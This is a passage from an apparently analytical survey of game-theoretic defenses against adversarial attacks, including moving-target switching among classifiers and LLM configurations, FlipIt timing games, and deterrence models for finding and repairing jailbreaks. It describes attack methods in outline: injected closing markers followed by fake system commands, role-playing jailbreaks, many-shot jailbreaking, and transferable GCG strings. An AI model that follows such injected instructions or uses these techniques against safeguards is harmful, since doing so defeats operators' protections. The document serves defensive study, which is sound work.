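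Drawing a filter at random for each request hides which filter will handle it, but the attacker's knowledge of each filter's weakness never goes out of date. Once the attacker has found a weakness in each of ten fixed filters, rotating among them gives the defender only the benefit of randomness. The attacker's knowledge becomes outdated only if the defender keeps introducing configurations that the attacker has not studied and that block the old attacks.

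### MTDeep and the limit set by transfer

In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) proposed classifying each image with a neural network drawn from a set. They call this a moving-target defense, but the networks in the set never change, so it is closer to the randomized classifiers of the previous section. The paper is still useful here because it measures transfer, which is how well an attack made for one defense works against another.

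MTDeep is a Bayesian Stackelberg game with two types of user. A legitimate user submits an ordinary image, and the payoff for both that user and the defender is the network's accuracy. An adversary picks one of several attacks, each made for one of the networks. The adversary's payoff is the fooling rate, the percentage of images the network gets wrong under the attack, and the defender's payoff is 100 minus that rate. The defender commits to a probability of using each network, based on the share of users it expects to be adversaries. The adversary knows the networks and learns the probabilities by probing the system. Sengupta and colleagues solve the game with the DOBSS program from the airport work.

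They first tried three networks of different designs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives the fooling rates.

| Network that classifies the image | Attack made for the convolutional network | Attack made for the multilayer perceptron | Attack made for the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.4 | 52.5 | 25.4 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 63.6 | 98.0 | 61.9 |
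| Recurrent | 64.3 | 75.9 | 90.4 |

The best single network is the convolutional one, which the adversary can fool 88.4 percent of the time. The equilibrium mixes the three networks with probabilities of 27.4, 6.1 and 66.5 percent, and every attack then succeeds about 71 percent of the time. Attacks made for one network can also fool the others. If each attack had fooled only the network it was made for, at the same rate, the best mixture would have lowered the success rate to 31 percent.

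Sengupta and colleagues summarize transfer in a number they call differential immunity. If the fooling rates of attack *u* range from *a*ᵤ to *b*ᵤ across the networks, it is

$$\delta = \min_u \left(1 - \frac{a_u}{b_u + 1}\right).$$

An attack scores 1 if it always fools one network and never fools another, and about 0.01 if it always fools every network. The immunity of the whole set is the lowest score of any attack. Here it is only 0.29, set by the attack made for the convolutional network, because that attack also fools the other two networks about 64 percent of the time.

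Six larger networks, trained on ImageNet, scored 0.34. The attacks were universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image. No network alone kept more than 22 percent accuracy against the attack made for it, while the equilibrium mixture kept 42 percent. The mixture leaves out VGG-16, one of the most robust networks in the set, and includes CaffeNet, one of the weakest. VGG-16 is very similar to VGG-19, which the mixture uses, and an attack made for either one fools the other about 73 percent of the time. CaffeNet fails against the attack made for it but is fairly resistant to those made for the other networks in the mixture. A defender choosing configurations therefore has to consider how differently they fail as well as how strong each one is.

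Switching among networks with equal probability can be worse than not switching. After adversarial training on the digits, the convolutional network alone had a worst-case fooling rate of 20 percent. Choosing among the three networks with equal probability raised the rate to about 23 percent, while the best mixture would have lowered it to 16 percent. These figures are uncertain because one of the attacks was tested on only 20 images.

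The mixture is also less accurate for legitimate users, averaging 91.7 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs against 95.5 percent for ResNet-152, the best single network. Under the paper's payoffs, this mixture beats ResNet-152 alone only if more than about 13 percent of users are adversaries. The 42 percent accuracy under attack is probably an overestimate, because every attack was designed for a single network. Dbouk and Shanbhag later showed with other networks that an attack designed for the whole mixture can do much more damage.

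### FlipIt: a game about when to move

MTDeep does not model timing. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) does, in a game designed with stealthy attacks on companies and governments in mind. Two players compete for a resource, such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment at a fixed cost, and neither learns of the other's moves until it moves itself. A player's benefit is the share of time it has control minus the cost of its moves per unit of time.

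Suppose both players move at regular intervals from a random starting time, and the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. Let α₀ and α₁ be the number of moves the defender and attacker make per hour, and *k*₀ and *k*₁ the costs of their moves, measured in hours of control. The attacker moves in a share α₁/α₀ of the defender's intervals, on average halfway through. The benefits are therefore

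$$\beta_0 = 1 - \frac{\alpha_1}{2\alpha_0} - k_0\alpha_0, \qquad \beta_1 = \frac{\alpha_1}{2\alpha_0} - k_1\alpha_1.$$

If a move costs the defender one hour of control and the attacker four, the Nash equilibrium has the defender moving every 8 hours and the attacker every 32. The defender has control seven-eighths of the time, and its moves cost the equivalent of one-eighth, so its net benefit is 3/4. The attacker's net benefit is zero.

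A defender who can commit does better by moving slightly more often than every 8 hours. The attacker then gains less than four hours of control per move on average, while each move costs the equivalent of four, so its best response is to stop playing. The defender keeps control all the time, for a benefit of just under 7/8. This is the leader's advantage from the first section, and as in the game with four outcomes, the leader needs a small margin to avoid a tie. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that a defender should keep the cost of its own moves as low as possible, for example by running servers as virtual machines that it can quickly restore from a clean copy.

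These results assume an attacker who gets no information during the game. If the attacker learns, each time it moves, when the defender last moved, it can work out a regular schedule and strike right after each reset. It then has control almost all the time, and the defender has to move more than once every four hours to make this unprofitable. The defender can instead randomize the gaps between its moves. If a reset is equally likely in every hour, however long ago the last one was, knowing the time of the last reset doesn't help the attacker.

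Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, apply this to company e-mail passwords. They assume that a reset costs $17, the average cost of a help-desk call for one at a beverage company, and that control of an account is worth $2 a day to either side. If passwords are reset on a fixed 90-day schedule, an attacker who knows the schedule controls the account virtually all the time. If the time between resets is random, the result depends on what a stolen password costs the attacker.

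| Cost of a stolen password | Defender's average gap between resets | Attacker's best response | Defender's benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 145 days | Steal it again every 37 days | $0.12 |
| $24 | 12 days | Stop attacking | $0.58 |

In the first case the attacker still has control about 88 percent of the time, so randomizing helps the defender only a little. Bowers and colleagues stress that the dollar figures are illustrative. Their example shows that frequent changes work mainly by making attacks unprofitable, which requires attacks to be expensive compared with resets.

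FlipIt also assumes that a move by the defender always restores control. Changing a password does this because the old one no longer opens the account, but updating a language model's safeguards may not, because an old jailbreak can still work.

### An illustration: how much of the time an attack works

A small model can combine timing with transfer. It is an illustration and uses no data from real systems. Suppose the attacker searches for a weakness in the current configuration and finds one at random times, at an average rate of λ per day. The defender replaces the configuration every τ days, and for now old attacks never work on a new configuration. At time *t* after a replacement, the chance that the attacker already has a working attack is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The average of this chance over the whole interval is the share of time exposed:

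$$E = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}}{\lambda\tau}.$$

This is also the attacker's share of control in a FlipIt game where the attacker moves at random times and the defender moves on a schedule. Exposure depends only on λτ, so an attacker who searches ten times faster cancels the benefit of replacing the configuration ten times as often. When λτ is small, exposure is about λτ/2.

Now suppose that an attack from an earlier configuration works on the new one with probability *q*. If it works, the attacker can strike from the start. Otherwise, it has to search as before, so the exposure becomes *q* + (1 − *q*)*E*. The table is for an attacker who finds one attack per day on average.

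| Time between replacements | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 1 day | 37% | 43% | 68% |
| 0.1 day | 5% | 14% | 52% |
| 0.01 day | 0.5% | 10% | 50% |

Exposure never falls below *q*, however fast the defender switches. When *q* is 0.5, going from ten replacements a day to a hundred reduces exposure by only about two percentage points. The table may understate exposure because it assumes that the attacker tries only one old attack. If an attacker has kept 20 old attacks, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of working on the new configuration, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one works. Real attacks on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but trying old attacks takes little effort.

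Exposure is the right measure when damage grows with the time the attacker has access, as with a stolen e-mail account, but not when the attacker needs only one success. In this model, switching does not delay the first success, because the attacker's search makes no gradual progress that a switch could destroy. With no transfer and ten replacements a day, the attacker has a 9.5 percent chance of finding an attack in each interval and a 63 percent chance of finding at least one in a day. The daily chance would be the same if the configuration never changed.

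If the search does build on earlier work, switching is far more effective. An attacker who needs exactly one day of uninterrupted work on one configuration finds nothing if the defender replaces it every 23 hours. The attacker's search time is therefore crucial. *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time*, from Tulane University, describes an online game, based partly on FlipIt, in which the player has to learn the distribution of the opponent's search time and plan moves around it. For language models, the effect of switching probably depends on the attack. A person who tries one famous jailbreak after another loses little when the configuration changes, while a program that refines a prompt over hundreds of rounds may lose most of its progress.

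### Switching defenses for language models

Researchers have applied several kinds of switching to language models. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) combine the answers of several chatbots. A separate model analyzes the query and the answers, and removes any answers that are unsafe or do not respond to the question. In a test with eight chatbots, they report that the attack success rate fell from 37.5 percent to zero and the refusal rate from 50 percent to zero. Much of this improvement may come from the filter, which would also help a single chatbot. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists two drawbacks of moving-target defenses, which are that they require extra computation and that different models can give the same results.

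*FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) presents a defense for companies that can reach a model only through its developer's interface and cannot change the model itself. The defense varies the settings that control how the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), including the temperature, which makes the choice more or less random, and settings that restrict the choice to the most likely tokens. It tests many combinations of settings on sample attacks, then draws one for each run, favoring those that resisted best. It also draws the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, from a pool of variants reworded by ChatGPT. In tests of five openly available models against four attacks, Chen and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 74 percent to as low as zero, and that the defense was the most effective of those compared on three of the five models.

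Changing the settings leaves the model unchanged, which limits how much it can help. Suppose a jailbreak makes the model 90 percent likely to begin its answer by agreeing and 10 percent likely to begin by refusing. Halving the standard temperature raises the chance of agreement to 99 percent, and doubling it lowers the chance to 75 percent. No temperature makes refusal more likely than agreement. If the model were instead 90 percent likely to refuse, doubling the temperature would raise the chance of agreement from 10 to 25 percent. Part of the measured improvement could therefore come from finding safer settings for each model, which a fixed configuration could also use. Changing the system prompt can do more because it changes the model's probabilities before temperature is applied.

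The third defense targets prompt injection. Many systems place the user's text between fixed markers and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in the text and follow it with a command that appears to come from the system. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, draw a new pair of markers for every request, a method they call polymorphic prompt assembling. An attacker who knows the whole list of *n* pairs but not the current draw succeeds with probability

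$$P = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{P},$$

where *P̄* is the average chance that an attack works despite guessing the wrong pair. With 100 pairs and a *P̄* of 5 percent, the result is 5.95 percent. With a million pairs, it is still 5 percent. *P̄* is the same kind of floor as *q* in the exposure model, and adding markers cannot lower it.

Wang and colleagues therefore also searched for markers with a low *P̄*. They started with 100 pairs, kept the best 20, had a language model generate variations, and tested each variation against versions of 20 strong attacks. Long rows of ordinary symbols with explicit labels worked best, and emoji worked badly. The researchers then ran 1,200 attacks of 12 kinds, five times each, on a system whose task was to summarize text.

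| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Role-playing attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.83% | 3.40% |
| GPT-4 | 1.92% | 2.40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% | 10.00% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.17% | 33.40% |

The method adds only 0.06 milliseconds per request, and Wang and colleagues report no loss of quality on ordinary requests. But the experiments do not compare random markers with one good pair used every time, so they don't show how much the switching contributes. In a separate test on GPT-3.5 with the same list of markers, the attack success rate ranged from 21 to 95 percent across five wordings of the instructions. The main test used the best of these wordings, the one with 21 percent, but only 1.83 percent of attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded there, so the result depends heavily on the attacks and markers chosen as well as the wording.

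The role-playing attacks on Llama point to a more basic weakness. An attack that persuades the model to adopt a character works whichever markers are drawn, so the attacker does not need to guess them. An adaptive attacker would look for prompts of this kind. Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

All of these figures come from the developers of the defenses. An independent adaptive test would have to search for prompts that work against the whole range of configurations at once, much as Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack did for mixtures of classifiers. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks broke two prompt-based defenses that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. Those defenses did not switch configurations, so the result may not fully carry over, but it is a good reason to distrust low attack success rates measured with attacks made for other systems.

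### Shared weaknesses and the cost of a real change

Configurations built from one language model share its parameters, and so share most of what it learned about which requests to refuse. If a jailbreak exploits a gap in that training, new markers or a different temperature won't close it. Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence of attacks to models that stay the same or keep most of their structure, which is also true of the model in their own defense.

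Using different models helps less than one might expect. The three classifiers that MTDeep used to recognize digits had different designs, but the attack made for one usually fooled the others. Sengupta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training networks on separate parts of the data did not stop attacks from transferring between them. Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text and often go through similar safety training, so they probably share some weaknesses. The GCG attack already exploits this by building its strings on openly available models and then using them against commercial ones.

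A defender therefore has to choose between easy switches that change little and harder ones that change more. The exposure model gives a rough idea of the tradeoff for an attacker who finds one attack a day. A switch that causes no loss itself but leaves half of old attacks working cannot bring exposure below 50 percent. Suppose a more thorough switch leaves only 5 percent of them working, but each switch causes a loss equal to 0.1 day of exposure. The best interval between switches is then about 0.55 day, and the total loss from exposure and switching is about 45 percent. If each thorough switch caused twice as much loss, the total would be about 60 percent and the less thorough switch would be better.

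Changing safeguards also causes problems for legitimate users. Companies that build products on a language model need it to behave predictably, and a prompt that worked yesterday may fail after a change meant to stop attackers. Users may also get a worse answer when the draw picks a weaker model, as happened with the ImageNet mixture, which lost 3.8 points of accuracy.

Replacing safeguards also makes testing harder, because each new configuration may have its own weaknesses, and Deep and colleagues found that some appear only after hundreds of rounds of attack. A developer who replaces safeguards several times a day has little time for tests that long, and may replace a well-tested configuration with one that is easier to exploit. Unlike patching a known hole, scheduled replacement can shut out an attacker nobody has noticed, but only if the new configuration stops the attack already in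 use.

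## Paying for discovery and repair: when the attacker is deterred

A developer can look for weaknesses in its safeguards and repair those it finds, instead of replacing the safeguards on a schedule. The defender commits to a budget for testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a remaining weakness. If the defender finds and closes weaknesses quickly enough, the attacker cannot expect to profit from searching and gives up. Economists studied this kind of spending for company computer systems long before anyone applied the idea to language models.

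### Spending against a fixed threat

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm that wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Attacks come with a fixed probability that the firm cannot change. Let *L* be the loss from a breach multiplied by that probability, and let *S*(*z*) be the chance that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent *z* on security. The net benefit of the spending is

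$$[S(0) - S(z)]\,L - z.$$

The firm should spend until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. In one family of functions that Gordon and Loeb study, *S*(*z*) = *S*(0)/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. If *L* is $400,000, half of attacks succeed before any spending, α is 0.00001 and β is 1, the firm should spend $41,421. This lowers the chance of success from 50 to about 35 percent and the expected loss from $200,000 to about $141,400.

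Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two families of functions relating spending to the chance of a breach, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss the firm would expect without it. Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently extended the result in 2012 to every function for which each further dollar cuts that chance by no larger a percentage than the dollar before. If the last dollar of the best spending *z* cuts the chance of a breach by a share *h*, every earlier dollar cut it by at least that share, so *S*(*z*) is at most *S*(0)e^(−*hz*). The last dollar also saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, so *hS*(*z*)*L* = 1. Writing *x* for *hS*(0)*L*, these give *z* ≤ *S*(0)*L* · ln(*x*)/*x*, and ln(*x*)/*x* is never more than 1/e.

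In the second family, *S*(*z*) = *S*(0)^(α*z* + 1), which makes very weak systems expensive to protect. With the same *L* and α, the firm should spend nothing if the initial chance of a successful attack is below about 0.12 or above about 0.70. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a firm may do best to concentrate its spending on moderately vulnerable information. They exclude catastrophic losses, where a firm would consider more than the average loss, and they assume that new spending has no fixed costs.

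### The price of deterrence

A fixed threat leaves no room for deterrence. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, therefore add an attacker who sees the defender's spending and then chooses how many attempts to make. They adapt a Cold War model of weapons deployment. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and costs the attacker *c*, and a breach is worth *G*. With *y* attempts, the attacker's expected profit is *G*[1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*] − *cy*. The attacker makes no attempt at all if

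$$s \le 1 - e^{-c/G}.$$

When *G* is ten times *c*, the limit is 9.5 percent. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that brings *s* down to this limit the price of deterrence. In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender 10 and is worth 10 to the attacker, an attempt costs the attacker 1, and *s* is 0.75/(*z* + 1).

| Defender's spending | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attacker's attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's spending plus expected loss |
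|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 0.93 | 9.28 |
| 1.74 | 0.27 | 3.64 | 0.69 | 8.61 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 2.99 | 0.38 | 7.85 |
| 6.88 | 0.095 | 0 | 0 | 6.88 |

The second row is the amount Gordon and Loeb's formula recommends against a single certain attack. Spending that much provokes the attacker into nearly twice as many attempts. The number of attempts peaks at 3.68, when the defender spends about 2.15, and then falls until the attacker gives up. Ebel and Mitra compare this to an arms race in which the poorer side eventually drops out. Here the defender does best to spend enough to deter the attacker completely, which costs 74 percent of the loss it would expect without spending, or twice Gordon and Loeb's limit.

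Full deterrence is not always worth its price. Ebel and Mitra prove that the defender's best choice is always either to deter the attacker completely, to spend a smaller amount, or to spend nothing, and that a small change in the initial weakness can change which of these is best. In an example with the second family of functions, a breach is worth $100,000 to both sides and an attempt costs $10,000. The defender should pay for deterrence if the initial chance of success is below about 0.80, and spend nothing if it is higher. Deterrence costs about $94,000 at that point.

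### Covering a finite list of attacks

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, apply this approach to AI systems and separate the cost of finding weaknesses from the cost of repairing them. Before modeling the attacker's choice, they ask whether a defender who keeps testing and repairing ever finishes. Their first result assumes a fixed list of *N* attacks and a defender who works in rounds. In every round, testers find each attack that still works with probability at least ε. Every repair takes effect by the next round, and later updates never undo it.

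A given attack then still works after *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^*t*. The chance that at least one of the *N* attacks still works is no more than the sum of these probabilities, so it is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*, which is no more than *N*e^(−ε*t*). To bring this down to δ, the defender needs at most

$$t = \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

rounds. For 10,000 attacks, an ε of 0.01 and a δ of 0.05, this is 1,221 rounds. A hundred times as many attacks would raise it only to 1,682, while halving ε would double it.

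The small effect of *N* is misleading because holding ε at 0.01 assumes a lot of testing. With 10,000 open attacks, testers would have to find an average of at least 100 in the first round. If they instead try one attack from the list at random each round, ε is 0.0001 and the bound rises to 122,061 rounds. Majumdar and Chavan calculate that the average in this case is about 97,900 rounds. The testers spend most of that time waiting to hit the last few open attacks.

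Repairs that stop more than the reported attack shorten the wait. If the 10,000 attacks fall into 100 equal families, and finding one member lets the defender close the whole family, the average drops to about 519 rounds. If each repair has at least an even chance of working, and a failed repair does no damage to earlier ones, replacing ε with ε/2 in the formula accounts for the failures and doubles the bound.

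### When new attacks keep appearing

The list of possible attacks on a language model grows as developers let it read longer inputs and use more tools. Many-shot jailbreaking, for instance, fills a prompt with invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests, so it works only on models that accept long prompts. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if testers have a lasting chance of finding each new attack, the defender eventually stops each one, though some attack may still be open at every moment.

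Suppose ten new attacks appear in each round and testers find each open attack with probability 0.01 per round. An attack then stays open for 100 rounds on average, and in the long run about 1,000 attacks are open at any time. The defender eventually closes each attack, but an attacker needs only one that is still open.

This result is compatible with the claim that no fixed set of guardrails can be complete. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues for that claim by adapting Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. For any *n*, there are infinitely many forbidden prompts that no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs, because only finitely many programs are that short. If a checker could prove that even one particular prompt has this property, a program could search through all possible proofs, find that one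 and print the prompt. For large *n*, this search program would be shorter than *n* bits, which is a contradiction. So the checker cannot prove some true statements of this kind.

Vassilev's proof does not establish the conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a checker can recognize a forbidden prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. A filter that blocks everything is useless, but it misses no harmful prompt. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a more careful result about outputs. For a model that can produce any text, an exact guard exists only if a program can always determine whether a given output breaks the policy. If no program can, any guard that stops every forbidden output must also block infinitely many allowed ones.

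Majumdar and Chavan accept Vassilev's conclusion that guardrails that never change are incomplete. But a defender who covers one more attack each round will eventually cover every attack, even though its guardrails are incomplete after any given round. This cannot happen with a finite list of attacks, because once updating has covered the whole list, the guardrails are complete, and the defender could have used them from the start had it known what to include. Vassilev also recommends searching for new harmful prompts and updating the policy, since an attack that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones.

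### A race to find one weakness

Since some weakness usually remains open, Majumdar and Chavan next ask whether it pays the attacker to look for it. Their Stackelberg game concerns a single weakness. The defender commits to a discovery rate *m* and a repair rate μ, and the attacker sees both and chooses its search effort *a*. Each unit of effort finds the weakness at a rate *r*, so the attacker finds it before the defender with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). It can then exploit the weakness until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ on average. If the attacker gains *v* per unit of time and pays *c* in advance for each unit of effort, its expected payoff is

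$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - ca.$$

More effort raises the chance of winning the race by less and less. The attacker therefore searches until the gain from a little more effort equals its cost:

$$\frac{v\,r\,m}{\mu\,(ra+m)^2} = c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a^* = \frac{1}{r}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v\,r\,m}{c\,\mu}} - m\right).$$

If this expression is zero or negative, the best response is not to search. That happens when

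$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}.$$

The first bit of effort gains the attacker *vr*/(*m*μ) per unit and costs *c* per unit. If that effort loses money, any further effort will too.

Suppose *r* is 0.2, *v* is 50, *c* is 1, *m* is 1 and μ is 2.5. The first bit of effort gains 4 per unit, so searching is worthwhile. The square root in the formula is 2, so the best effort is (2 − 1)/0.2 = 5. The attacker wins the race half the time and then has the weakness for 0.4 units of time on average, so the expected compromise time is 0.2. Its payoff is 50 × 0.2 − 5 = 5. If the defender raises *m* to 4, *m*μ reaches 10, which equals *vr*/*c*, so the attacker stops searching. The table shows this and other combinations.

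| Discovery rate *m* | Repair rate μ | Attacker's effort | Chance of compromise | Expected compromise time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.14 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.07 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in Ebel and Mitra's model, a modest improvement in the defense can make the attacker work harder. When *m* rises from 0.25 to 1, the attacker's effort rises from 3.75 to 5, although the chance of compromise still falls. Doubling the discovery rate and doubling the repair rate have the same effect on that chance, but faster repair also shortens each compromise. Shorter compromises help the defender only if the attacker's gain grows with time, so only discovery would deter someone who needs a single answer from a language model.

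### When deterrence is worth buying

The defender compares the cost of a higher discovery rate with the loss it prevents. Suppose the defender loses *L* per unit of compromise time, the repair rate stays fixed, and each extra unit of *m* costs κ. Majumdar and Chavan find that if κ is low, the defender's best policy is to buy just enough discovery to deter the attacker. If κ is intermediate, the best policy is to buy some discovery and accept that attacks will continue, and if κ is high, it is to buy none. The table continues the example from a starting *m* of 1, with μ fixed at 2.5 and *L* at 50.

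| Cost κ per unit of *m* | Best *m* | Spending | Remaining expected loss | Total | Cost of full deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 5.33 | 3.33 | 8.67 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 7.50 | 9.75 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 18 |

At a κ of 3, full deterrence would cost less than doing nothing, but stopping at 2.78 is better still. The last step to deterrence is expensive because every unit of discovery costs the same, while each one prevents less loss than the one before. When the starting level does not already deter the attacker, deterrence is the best choice only if

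$$\kappa \le \frac{Lc}{2vr}.$$

In the example, the limit on κ is 2.5. It is proportional to *L*, so a defender who stands to lose ten times as much should pay for deterrence up to a κ of 25.

The defender can do better by also buying faster repair. Suppose a unit of μ costs 1. When κ is 2, the cheapest way to deter the attacker is to raise *m* to 2.24 and μ to 4.47, for a total of 4.44 instead of 6. When κ is 3, the defender still prefers not to deter, but it now buys a little discovery and much more repair, and its total falls from 8.67 to 5.30. The faster repair leaves the chance of compromise at one in six but cuts the expected compromise time by more than half, so a developer that counted only successful attacks would see no improvement.

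Majumdar and Chavan's formulas agreed closely with numerical optimization on 300 random settings and with simulated races. These checks confirm the algebra, but the parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured *m*, μ or the attacker's costs for a deployed language model.

### How far a repair reaches

Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that a repair stops a whole family of attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested six jailbreak strategies on three language models, each with an input filter. They gave the defender one successful example of each strategy, had a language model write many imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests, and retrained the filter on these. The attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, fell by an average of 99.6 percent for new attacks of the same kind.

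The rate fell by 93.6 percent against variants the defender had not seen, such as Morse code where the examples used a Caesar cipher. The least flexible repairs did worse on variants. A list of text patterns, for example, worked well on the original strategies but much less well on altered ones. The retrained filter also refused few additional harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues think this is partly because they trained and tested it on ordinary conversations from the same collection.

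The researchers chose the variants in advance, so no attacker searched for a way around the repaired filter. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat all three defenses that relied on training against known attacks, which suggests that the families are smaller against a determined attacker. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak after it happens. If the developer can't, the discovery rate is low however good the repairs are.

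Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how quickly repairs go out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. Retraining it weekly on its own judgments, with no new human labels, cut the missed share from 4 to 0.3 percent when the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless requests.

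These results favor steady repair, but under easy conditions. The jailbreaks were general-purpose prompts that people wrote and shared online, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it. They note that a detector can learn from its own labels only while jailbreaks change slowly, because it will mislabel a completely new kind. For new kinds, they propose a second method that combines a suspicious prompt with several known harmful questions and checks whether the model answers them. This method missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some new kinds that the retrained detector did not.

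### Whether repairs last

Developers can update a separate filter within days and keep it when they change the model behind it. Repairs inside the model are less likely to last. Majumdar and Chavan cite work by Qi and colleagues, who found that further training can disrupt a model's safety training. Fine-tuning a model to improve its coding may therefore reopen weaknesses the developer had fixed.

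If closed attacks reopen even rarely, the defender never finishes. Suppose testers find and close each open attack with probability 0.01 per round, and each closed attack reopens with probability 0.001. In the long run about 9 percent of attacks are open, or 909 out of 10,000. If closed attacks never reopened, all 10,000 would probably be closed after 1,221 rounds, according to the coverage formula. If they reopen a tenth as often, about 99 remain open.

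Majumdar and Chavan propose that the developer keep a growing collection of known attacks and a collection of harmless requests, and release an update only if it blocks every attack and no harmless request. If a safeguard's responses vary randomly, blocking an attack once proves little. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attack works less than 1 percent of the time, the developer needs 299 failed attempts in a row, or about 3 million attempts for 10,000 known attacks. The check also covers only recorded attacks, so an update may reopen an unrecorded variant that an earlier repair happened to block, without the developer detecting it.

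### What the defender has to know about the attacker

The deterrence condition depends on the attacker's gain *v*, search skill *r* and cost *c*, none of which the defender observes directly. Small errors in estimating them do little harm, because the attacker's effort rises gradually from zero. In the example, an *m* of 4 just deters an attacker with a *v* of 50. If the true *v* is 55, the chance of compromise is about 5 percent, and if it is 100, the chance is 29 percent. Small errors do more harm in games where they make the attacker switch to a different target.

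A stronger attacker doesn't always call for a stronger defense. Suppose κ is 2 and repair speed is fixed. If *v* is 50, the defender should raise *m* to 4. If *v* is 100, deterrence would take an *m* of 8, which is no longer worth its cost, and the defender does best with an *m* of about 3.1. Mistakenly staying at 4 would raise the total cost only from 11.75 to 11.86. The more serious consequence is that a defender who expected no attacks and a cost of 6 would face a high chance of compromise.

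Cheaper attacks raise the product *m*μ needed for deterrence, just as more valuable ones do. If automated tools cut the cost of searching to a tenth, the defender needs ten times the product to deter the same attacker. It can make both discovery and repair about 3.2 times as fast, or discovery alone ten times as fast. The same tools can help the defender search, so the net effect depends on whose costs fall more.

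The attacker can also gain by misleading the defender about what it wants, as in Gan and colleagues' security games. Ebel and Mitra note that either side could spread false estimates of its gains or losses to push the other into a bad decision, but they don't analyze this. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, an attacker who convinces the defender that it values a weakness at 25 would face an *m* of only 2, since that is enough to deter the attacker it pretends to be. If it actually values the weakness at 50, it would then succeed 29 percent of the time. The defender could discover the deception from the attacks, unless the attacker strikes rarely or hides its successes.

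## Which assumptions hold for language-model misuse

The Stackelberg model fits some ways of deploying a language model much better than others. A developer may publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. It may instead keep the model on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, which lets it keep logs, ban accounts, repair safeguards and reserve some capabilities for approved users. A company may also build a model into an agent, a program that reads web pages and documents and takes actions for a user. Someone can then plant a prompt injection, text meant to redirect the agent, in a page it reads. Majumdar and Chavan point out that the system therefore faces an attack even when the user's request is harmless.

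| | Published weights | Hosted model | Agent that reads outside pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the defender change its move? | No, old copies keep working | Yes, at any time | Yes, even after the attacker has planted a page |
| What does the attacker see? | The whole model | Its answers to requests | Often nothing, unless the agent's actions reach the attacker |
| Does the defender see the attacker? | No | Yes, though often behind a false identity | It sees the page but rarely the author |
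| Can the defender list the targets? | No | Only as broad categories | Yes, as the actions the agent may take |

The most detailed evidence on misuse comes from companies that host models, because they keep the logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, says they are not typical, and can describe only the misuse it detected. Nobody keeps such logs for downloaded models, which attackers can use most freely, so evidence of their misuse is the most limited.

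### Whether the defender can move again

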